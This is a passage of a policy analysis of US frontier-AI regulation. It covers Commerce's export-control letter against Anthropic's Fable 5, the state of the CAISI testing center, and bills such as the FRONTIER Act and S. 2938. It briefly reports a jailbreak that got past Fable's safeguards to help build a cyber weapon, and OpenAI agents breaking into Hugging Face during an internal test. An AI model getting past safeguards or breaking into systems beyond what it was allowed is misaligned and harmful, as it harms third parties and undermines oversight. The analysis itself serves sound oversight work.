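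BIS itself had said that this kind of access is not an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says companies have widely relied on, it held that remote use of cloud software is outside the regulations if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule defined "release" narrowly, so that a merely theoretical chance to see the technology doesn't count. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked it.

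Commerce's best reply is that a Chinese laboratory might obtain much of what the weights contain, without holding them, through distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. But the regulations already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. There seems little reason to treat extracting a model through millions of questions more strictly.

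Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He notes that the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. If the model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer could be an export. This would support a control on dangerous answers, but would not easily support a ban on all foreign use unless the filters were failing. The letter named the two models but did not specify any kind of answer.

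### Review inside and outside the government

When a company applies for an ordinary export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments can review the application. "Is informed" letters don't need their formal sign-off. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was necessary. Commerce thus made its first decision about a frontier model by a legal route that let it skip the other departments. This matters for the argument that licensing belongs in Commerce because the department can borrow weapons expertise from Energy.

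Kessler also told the committee that BIS doesn't assess the risks of models itself, and that this is the job of CAISI, Commerce's testing center. So in July, separate parts of the department handled licensing and testing, and nobody had published the finding that connected them.

Courts have less power than usual to review such decisions. Section 4821(a) of title 50 of the US Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts most export control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. A company therefore can't use the ordinary argument that an agency acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. It can still try to argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but these cases are harder to win because a badly reasoned decision can still be lawful.

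The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, called an earlier version of this exemption unnecessary in 1991 and recommended its repeal. It thought judges could review export decisions if Congress designed the procedure to limit the burden on foreign policy and national security. Congress still included the exemption in the 2018 law. A licensing statute that extended BIS's present powers to AI would include the exemption unless its drafters removed it.

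Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June. It argued that Commerce's letter exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge has therefore decided whether remote use of a model is an export, and Commerce could send the same letter again.

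### The case for the letter and the case against

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the government. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarizes, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that someone could get past Fable's safeguards and use it to make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials turned to export law as a last resort. Kessler denied that a complaint from a rival or business partner had driven the decision. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call".

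Anthropic's own description of its models supports part of this case. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. If somebody could remove those safeguards altogether, foreign intelligence services would have good reason to try, and a government that waited for a rulemaking would act months too late. Mayer Brown considers the legal theory unprecedented but agrees that the publicly reported capabilities give some factual basis for the fear.

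The dispute is therefore mainly about how much the jailbreak unlocked, which Anthropic says was very little. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable had, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry.

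Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the answer. The government could have rebutted it by publishing its own evaluation with sensitive details removed, but has not. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the testers to whom Kessler attributed the government's risk assessments had a high opinion of the safeguards that prompted the letter. Strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it makes Commerce's case look weak.

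There may have been another reason for the letter. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That would explain the reference to military intelligence much better than the Amazon research does. But the report has only one source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

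Anthropic also had reason to suspect retaliation. In February and March, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. When Commerce sent its letter in June, Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. In August a federal judge struck down the supply chain designation and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She called the government's record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

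Hegseth's satisfaction doesn't show why Lutnick acted. The government had reportedly approved Fable before its release, and Commerce lifted the control within three weeks, which would be strange in a campaign to destroy the company. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, also had to delay the broad release of a model. But OpenAI got a request, while Anthropic got a letter backed by criminal penalties, and the administration reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities. The evidence that Commerce acted on weak facts and without a standard is stronger than the evidence that it acted out of spite. A company that receives such a letter could seldom tell which explanation was true, and it has few legal means of finding out.

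The episode also made the June order's process less voluntary. At the July hearing, Rep. Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers don't follow the process. Developers who take part therefore avoid a penalty that Congress never attached to the scheme.

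Both sides' public positions are compatible with a statute. Anthropic said in its first statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Kessler told the House that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but said he did not think more regulation means more national security.

### Domestic use

Americans lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users, although Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use the model. The power to license exports shut down a product at home only because Anthropic's login system didn't verify nationality. If Anthropic or a competitor added that check, the same letter would have a much smaller effect inside the country.

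| Situation | Does export law reach it? |
|---|---|
| A company sends weights to a server abroad | Yes, if the weights are a controlled item |
| A foreign employee works with the weights in the United States | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A customer abroad sends prompts to a model | Disputed; BIS's earlier opinions point to no |
| A foreign national in the United States sends prompts | Disputed; Commerce would have to show a "release" |
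| A citizen or permanent resident uses the model in the United States | No |
| A developer trains a model using only American staff | No |
| Anyone downloads weights that a developer has published without restrictions | Generally no |

The last row describes as large a limit on Commerce's power as the row on American users does. The Institute for Law & AI notes that software anyone can obtain and pass on is generally exempt from export controls, so Commerce could stop a closed model but probably not an open one with the same abilities. Harvard Law Review argues that Anthropic could have claimed this exemption for Fable, but that seems doubtful because Anthropic never gave its users the software.

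The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further and argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of goods with serial numbers. That is right for a model whose weights anyone can download, but a closed model is easier to stop than a shipment of chips. Fable ran on servers that Anthropic and a few cloud companies controlled, and Anthropic had turned it off by midnight.

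Export law can't deal with dangers that arise inside the country, such as an American extremist who wants help with a pathogen, because nothing is being exported. Commerce also can't use it to require tests before training, or to supervise a company that uses a dangerous model only internally with American staff. It could disrupt a company by barring its foreign engineers, but the company would then lose some of the people best able to fix the problem. On 26 June Lutnick had to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos restriction.

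Export licensing burdens foreigners, including those from friendly countries. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption and Trump refused, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Some European lawmakers began to describe American control over AI models as a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own. Commerce's export power made it consider first whether users were American, whereas a safety licence would depend on whether a model was too dangerous for anyone to use.

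### Chips for China

Commerce has regulated chip exports under familiar law. Nvidia and its competitor AMD make physical products that BIS has put on its control list, and they need licences to sell the advanced ones to China. The pressure on Commerce over chips has come from a few very rich sellers.

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for this and had built a close relationship with Trump. A *New York Times* investigation, cited by Lau and colleagues, found that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy the chips or assemble servers with them. Some of the companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

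On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. About a quarter were for Tencent (150,000) and Alibaba (75,000), both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia said it had since stopped H200 shipments to China.

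A month after the date of those records, Lutnick cut off British and Canadian users of Fable because Chinese military intelligence might obtain it. The two policies do not strictly contradict each other, since the H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip and an official might think a model that finds software flaws more urgent than hardware that could train one later. But Commerce would find it hard to claim that it had applied a consistent standard of risk from China. Nvidia won its approvals after months of access to the president, while Anthropic had spent the spring in court against his administration.

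The records are limited evidence of capture, partly because they count only approvals. A fair test would also need the number of applications that Commerce refused or left unanswered. Also, the White House made the important decision, and BIS staff may have opposed the sales or simply carried out the president's policy. In Barkow's terms, the industry influenced the official above the agency, who can dismiss its head at will. The Energy Department would not protect against that, because the same president controls it.

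The Megaspeed case concerns Commerce's own staff more directly. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and large Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped restricted chips reach China. According to Lau and colleagues, the *Times* reported that Commerce agents investigated the company for months on suspicion of smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

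Referring a smuggling case to prosecutors can be the most serious step an agency takes, and the order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia's lawyers caused the referral. But Commerce could also have put Megaspeed on its own Entity List, and it did not do so until 23 November 2026, about a year after the referral and weeks after newspapers began reporting on the company. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank cited by S&P Global, found in July that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. At the same time, BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

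House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but have not yet established that the holdings did. The question matters for AI licensing even without a finding, because S. 5616 would have made the Secretary the final judge of appeals, and any Secretary with a business background may have relatives who own shares in AI companies. A licensing statute could require a Secretary with such a conflict to hand the case to someone else.

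Commerce tightened its policy on 16 November with an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule was public, whereas Commerce had addressed remote use of models in a private letter. Members of both parties want to go further and take some decisions away from the department, as Congress tends to do when it doubts that an agency will use its discretion well. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, would permanently bar companies from selling China their most advanced chips and stop Chinese customers from using those chips remotely.

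### Who coordinates frontier AI now

By late summer, authority over frontier models was split among several agencies. The NSA decided which models the June order covered, the Treasury and two security agencies ran the framework, CAISI tested models, and BIS could stop foreign access to them. In July, Spencer Fane complained that no agency was clearly responsible for AI governance.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so choosing him continues the June order's preference for intelligence officials over civilian regulators. The appointment gives the president one person to hold responsible, but it does not amend the Export Control Reform Act,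 which assigns licensing to the Secretary of Commerce. To repeat what it did to Anthropic, the administration would still need Commerce to send the letter.

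## The Commerce testing center and the FRONTIER Act of 2026

BIS leaves the assessment of AI models to CAISI, Commerce's testing center. A licensing office at Commerce would probably rely on CAISI for technical judgement too, so the center's condition matters as much as the department's legal powers. By November 2026 the center had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and it had stopped publishing its findings.

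### What the center can do

The Biden administration set up the center as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It is part of NIST and has never had the power to make developers submit models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their major new models before and after release. Later that year it published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both done with its British counterpart. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

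The center has at least once found a danger that a developer had missed. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the center's testers had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws. This is good evidence of the testers' skill, but it concerned the security of a product, not what a model could help someone build.

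Since then, the center has suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Without those reports, outsiders can't check the center's work, and developers can't learn from one another's results what the government considers dangerous.

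The center's $10 million budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher who had joined in 2024, left at about the same time. The head of NIST has also been acting director since Fall left.

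The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions. Such a request would break no law, because no statute defines the center's duties or reporting line. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

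More money would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with many steps), told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made while booking it. Testers at the Energy Department or a new agency would face the same difficulty.

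### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first planned to build on the center. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June, would have given it a basis in law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and power to pay technical experts more than the General Schedule allows. The $100 million would have been ten times the center's present budget and more than its British counterpart's. The center would have written voluntary standards, evaluated AI systems and licensed private auditors.

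The draft would also have let Commerce use the Energy Department's computers and weapons specialists while keeping control of the licensing. Energy and NIST would have run a joint program in which the national laboratories, other agencies and private groups tested AI systems. The laboratories would have charged for what they supplied unless the Secretary of Commerce waived payment.

A narrower bill moved faster. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a measure by Obernolte to put the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text of H.R. 9363 published by the House Science Committee (2026) would have required Commerce to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST within 60 days of enactment.

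### The July bill

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which doesn't mention the testing center. The bill would give nearly all the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post created only by a line in the definitions telling the Secretary to appoint one. This is probably lawful, because the Constitution lets Congress give department heads the power to appoint lesser officials, but Commerce's other under secretaries need the Senate's consent. S. 5616, the Senate bill of 2024, would also have required Senate consent.

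| Subject | Draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | CAISI, under a director | An under secretary, with no office described |
| Money | $100 million a year authorized for three years | None authorized |
| Fees | From licensed auditors and large developers | From large developers, to cover the cost of registering them |
| Hiring | Special authority and higher pay for experts | No special authority |
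| Who must hire a licensed auditor | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Power to halt a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| State laws displaced | Any aimed at the development of AI models, for three years | Those on risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, with no end date |

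Losing the whistleblower protection would hurt a small office in particular, because employees are the cheapest source of information about what a company is doing. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, but it has been in a House committee since May 2025.

The July bill sorts developers into three groups. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents to Commerce. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, register every year and hire an outside auditor to check whether it follows the framework. "Very large" developers, the group in the last column of the table, must also hire an auditor licensed by Commerce. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, supporters said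 that tying the duties to spending on AI research would spare smaller innovators needless red tape.

The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by regulation but could not lower them. The bill requires the under secretary to consider more efficient algorithms, which would normally be a reason to lower the computation threshold. If a dangerous model needed only 10^25 operations in 2028, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

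### Licences for auditors

The FRONTIER Act licenses auditors and not models, so a developer could release a model without anyone's permission.

To get a licence, an auditor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The under secretary could convene expert panels for advice. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence, ignored its plan or used obsolete methods. An auditor could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the auditor had identified the fault and the developer had failed to correct it.

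A very large developer would have to give its auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the auditor would send a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it would respond to any recommendations, and the auditor would then have seven days to judge whether that response was enough. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier result.

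The auditor would have to decide whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment depends on values as much as engineering. If a model could speed up drug discovery but also help someone make a pathogen, one auditor might pass it and another fail it, even if they agreed on every test result. If models needed a licence, a public official would make that judgment.

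A failing report would have little direct effect. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for not hiring an auditor, denying it access, missing a report or misleading Commerce, but not for failing to carry out the auditor's recommendations. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then use the emergency power. For lesser risks, the main pressure would be publicity, because the developer would have to post a redacted version of the report online.

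*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, accurately calls it "a visibility bill at heart", and visibility is worth having. The Associated Press notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted the work of outside evaluators but can currently limit their access or stop using them. The bill would end that freedom for the largest developers.

Developers would still choose their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on whether the auditing firms are independent. It also protects auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may persuade firms to enter a new and risky business, but it removes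 one of the usual reasons for a private inspector to be careful.

Congress could have the government do the assessments itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. That is persuasive for so small a market, but only if the government has enough assessors. The paper also considers a plan that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but give it no power to block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The paper concludes that such a requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to do the evaluations.

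### The emergency order

The emergency power covers the development, release and internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

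Suppose the Secretary decides on 1 March that a model meets this test. The Secretary normally has to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step by explaining in writing that there is no time. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The order must give a preliminary reason, state what would lead the Secretary to lift it, and describe any correction that would remove the risk.

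The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary may choose a hearing officer to conduct it. The Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer applies on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April, 45 days after it began, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on a full written finding. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

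The developer could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful. Until the final order, no court could review the provisional one, except on a constitutional claim. The June ban on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a company under an equally short provisional order might never present its evidence to a judge. The procedure would still be much better than Lutnick's letter. Congress would also receive a copy of each order within three days.

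Defying an order would bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring up to 10 years in prison. An order would cover modified copies and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. It would bind other people only if they knew about it and acted with the developer, so it would do little about weights that strangers had already downloaded.

Under this procedure, the Secretary must consult the under secretary but does not need the under secretary's agreement. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if Commerce has already published methods that bear on the question, so a department that had published none could act with less analysis. The bill gives neither official the power to demand a model for testing, so the Secretary would depend on auditors' reports, incident reports and whatever access the developer allowed.

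The emergency power would be the only way for any federal actor, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act. This limit might not have stopped the June letter, however. A future Secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and argue that the law did not apply. The bill would work better if it explicitly covered export controls on models.

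### Rules in 180 days

Critics of the July bill say its office is too small to meet its deadlines. The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations, covering the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. Two confidential reporting systems, one for incidents and one for catastrophic risks, would be due by the same date.

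The regulations would have to go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public responses before issuing a final rule. The White House's regulatory office can ordinarily take up to 90 days to review a significant rule before an agency proposes it and up to 90 more before the agency finalizes it. Two full reviews would use up the whole 180 days. Even with quick reviews, the under secretary would have to publish proposals within about three months. In that time, the Secretary would also have to find an under secretary, who would then have to find staff. The bill authorizes no money for this work, so Commerce would have to pay the first salaries from existing funds.

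The sponsors do not appear to have answered the criticism directly, but the bill's design suggests how they might. Trahan's summary calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". Private auditors would do the technical work, and the Attorney General and state attorneys general would take violators to court. The Secretary could also assign people from the testing center to the under secretary, since both are in Commerce.

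The reply is stronger for the office's routine work than for its first six months. If five developers were in the top group, they would send Commerce at least 20 quarterly summaries of internal risks a year. Their auditors would send at least 10 assessments, and the developers would file 10 responses. A few dozen capable people could read these 40 documents and follow up on the worst problems, though incidents would add to the load. Writing rules for a new kind of auditor in the first six months would be harder, and the testing center is unlikely to have staff to spare because it is short of money and leaders.

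Delay would matter most in licensing auditors. A very large developer would have up to a year to hire an auditor after Commerce first licensed one with capacity to take on the work. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and Commerce issued both the rules and a licence on the last permitted day, 28 August 2027, developers could wait until 28 August 2028 to hire. The first assessment might not arrive until the end of February 2029. If the office licensed nobody, the duty to hire an auditor would never begin. The Secretary could use the emergency power to halt models from the first day, long before there was a working system for finding out which ones were dangerous.

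States might lose their own powers in the meantime. According to Trahan's summary, the bill is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The section that overrides state law has no delayed start, but large developers would not owe a federal safety framework for a year after enactment. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers under the new law. Barkow recommends this kind of link with state officials as a safeguard against capture. But the attorneys general would have less to enforce while the under secretary was still writing the rules.

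### Trahan's revision

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. He also wanted to add language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The bill was still in committee when Democrats won the House.

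On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the revision would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, and that its text had not been released a week later. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting. It would require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

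The revision reportedly also creates an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary whom the Senate would have to confirm. If the final text includes this, it would answer part of the criticism, because the office would exist in law and senators could question its head before the appointment. But an assistant secretary ranks below the under secretary who runs BIS. The post could also stay empty through the months when the rules were due, because a Republican president would choose the nominee and a Democratic Senate would vote. The law could avoid this by naming an official to act until the Senate confirmed someone. The June draft's $100 million a year would still do more for technical capacity, since confirmation would not supply money or testers.

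### Rival plans

Anthropic's draft bill would require Commerce to persuade a federal judge before halting a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could issue the order first, and a judge might not review it for six weeks. Judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in an emergency, so Anthropic's version could be fast when the evidence is strong. It would be slower when the danger was uncertain or the evidence classified, which is likely with a new model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a rule that makes its products harder to stop, but its experience in June showed how little a company can do when the Secretary acts alone. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary halt a model immediately and requiring a judge to review the order within a few days.

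Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, the same day as Trahan's summary. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. It would also have outsiders check developers' work, create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and leave states free to go further. The announcement does not name the agency that would hold the emergency power. Beyer said the sponsors were still working on the text with the committees of jurisdiction. Members of those committees have a stake in which department is chosen, because the choice helps decide which committee oversees it.

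Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has proposed giving shutdown authority to the Department of Homeland Security rather than Commerce, Energy or a new regulator. Under his AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. The department would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to switch off their systems. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, wants the bill passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast.

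Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. Lieu's bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach to Commerce within 72 hours.

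## The 2025 Senate bill that chose the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025. It would put an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department rather than Commerce, and anyone releasing a model above the compute threshold would have to take part. The bill has only two operative sections, and most of the disagreement about it comes from terms it leaves undefined.

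### What developers would owe

The bill covers any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train, whether or not it is general-purpose and regardless of its developer's revenue. Anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system also counts as a developer, so a ten-person company that adapted a large open model for hospitals could owe the same duties as OpenAI. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition by rule, but Congress would have to enact a joint resolution approving it before it took effect, so the threshold would be about as hard to change as under S. 5616.

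Each developer would have to take part in the program and give the Secretary, on request, any materials the program needs, including the system's code, training data, weights and interface engine, and detailed information about its training and architecture. Under S. 5616, officials would have seen only the results of tests that the developer ran, whereas the 2025 bill would let Energy load the weights onto its own computers and test the model as often as it liked. But the 2025 bill sets no security rules for these files, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal. Energy has secure buildings that could hold the files, but the bill does not require officials to store them there.

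MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill as a first step but sees a weakness in not requiring developers to disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. The bill may reach further, because it counts someone "taking steps to initiate a training run" as a developer, so the Energy Department could arguably ask for information during training. Ignoring the request would bring the same fine as an improper release. However, the department would first have to know about the training run, and nobody has to report one.

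The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no upper limit, whereas S. 5616 set the same figure as the maximum. The minimum fine for a single day might put the ten-person company out of business. The bill doesn't say who would set the amount, who would collect it, or whether the fine is civil or criminal.

The bill's bar on release also has no starting date of its own, so it would apply from enactment, while Energy would have 90 days to establish the program. Because "deploy" includes selling access to a model, the bar would cover products already on the market. A court would have to decide whether selling any frontier model was illegal until the program began, or whether nobody could have a duty to join a program that didn't exist. It would almost certainly choose the second reading, but the sponsors could have avoided the question by adding a sentence to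 the bill.

### Whether the bill creates a licence

The bill does not create a licence in law. Developers would not apply for approval, officials would not rule on their models, and the models would not have to meet any standard. A developer may release a model once it has taken part in the program and handed over what Energy requested. If Energy's testers found that a model gave excellent advice on making nerve gas, the program would have to send the developer a formal report identifying the risk. The developer could still lawfully release the model the next day, and Energy's only remedy would be to tell Congress.

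Press accounts have described the bill as stricter than its text. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's safety criteria, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) wrote of testing and approval before deployment. The text has no such criteria and does not mention approval.

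The bill could still work like a licence because it does not define "participate". Energy could argue that a developer has not participated until testing is finished. The bill sets no deadline for finishing tests, so a developer would in effect be waiting for permission, and an understaffed program could hold up a release for months without finding a danger. The requirement that the program "offer" testing gives some support to a narrower reading, since it suggests that a developer could decline. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Energy could not count on a court agreeing with it. But few companies would want to risk $1 million a day to challenge Energy in court.

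Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a post on a blog about security regulation, draws a similar distinction, arguing that the bill gives Energy no power of regulatory oversight but that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The bill itself would require Energy to prepare for such regulation by sending Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. Energy would update the plan every year until the program ended, which would happen after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

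The plan would also suggest whether permanent oversight needs a new office in an existing agency, a new agency or more money. S. 2938 therefore gives Energy the work only temporarily and leaves the permanent choice for later. Testing models before designing a regulator makes sense. But Energy would be advising Congress on whether Energy should keep the work, and if the program opened on the last permitted day, the advice would rest on at most nine months of testing.

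### The reasons given and the objections

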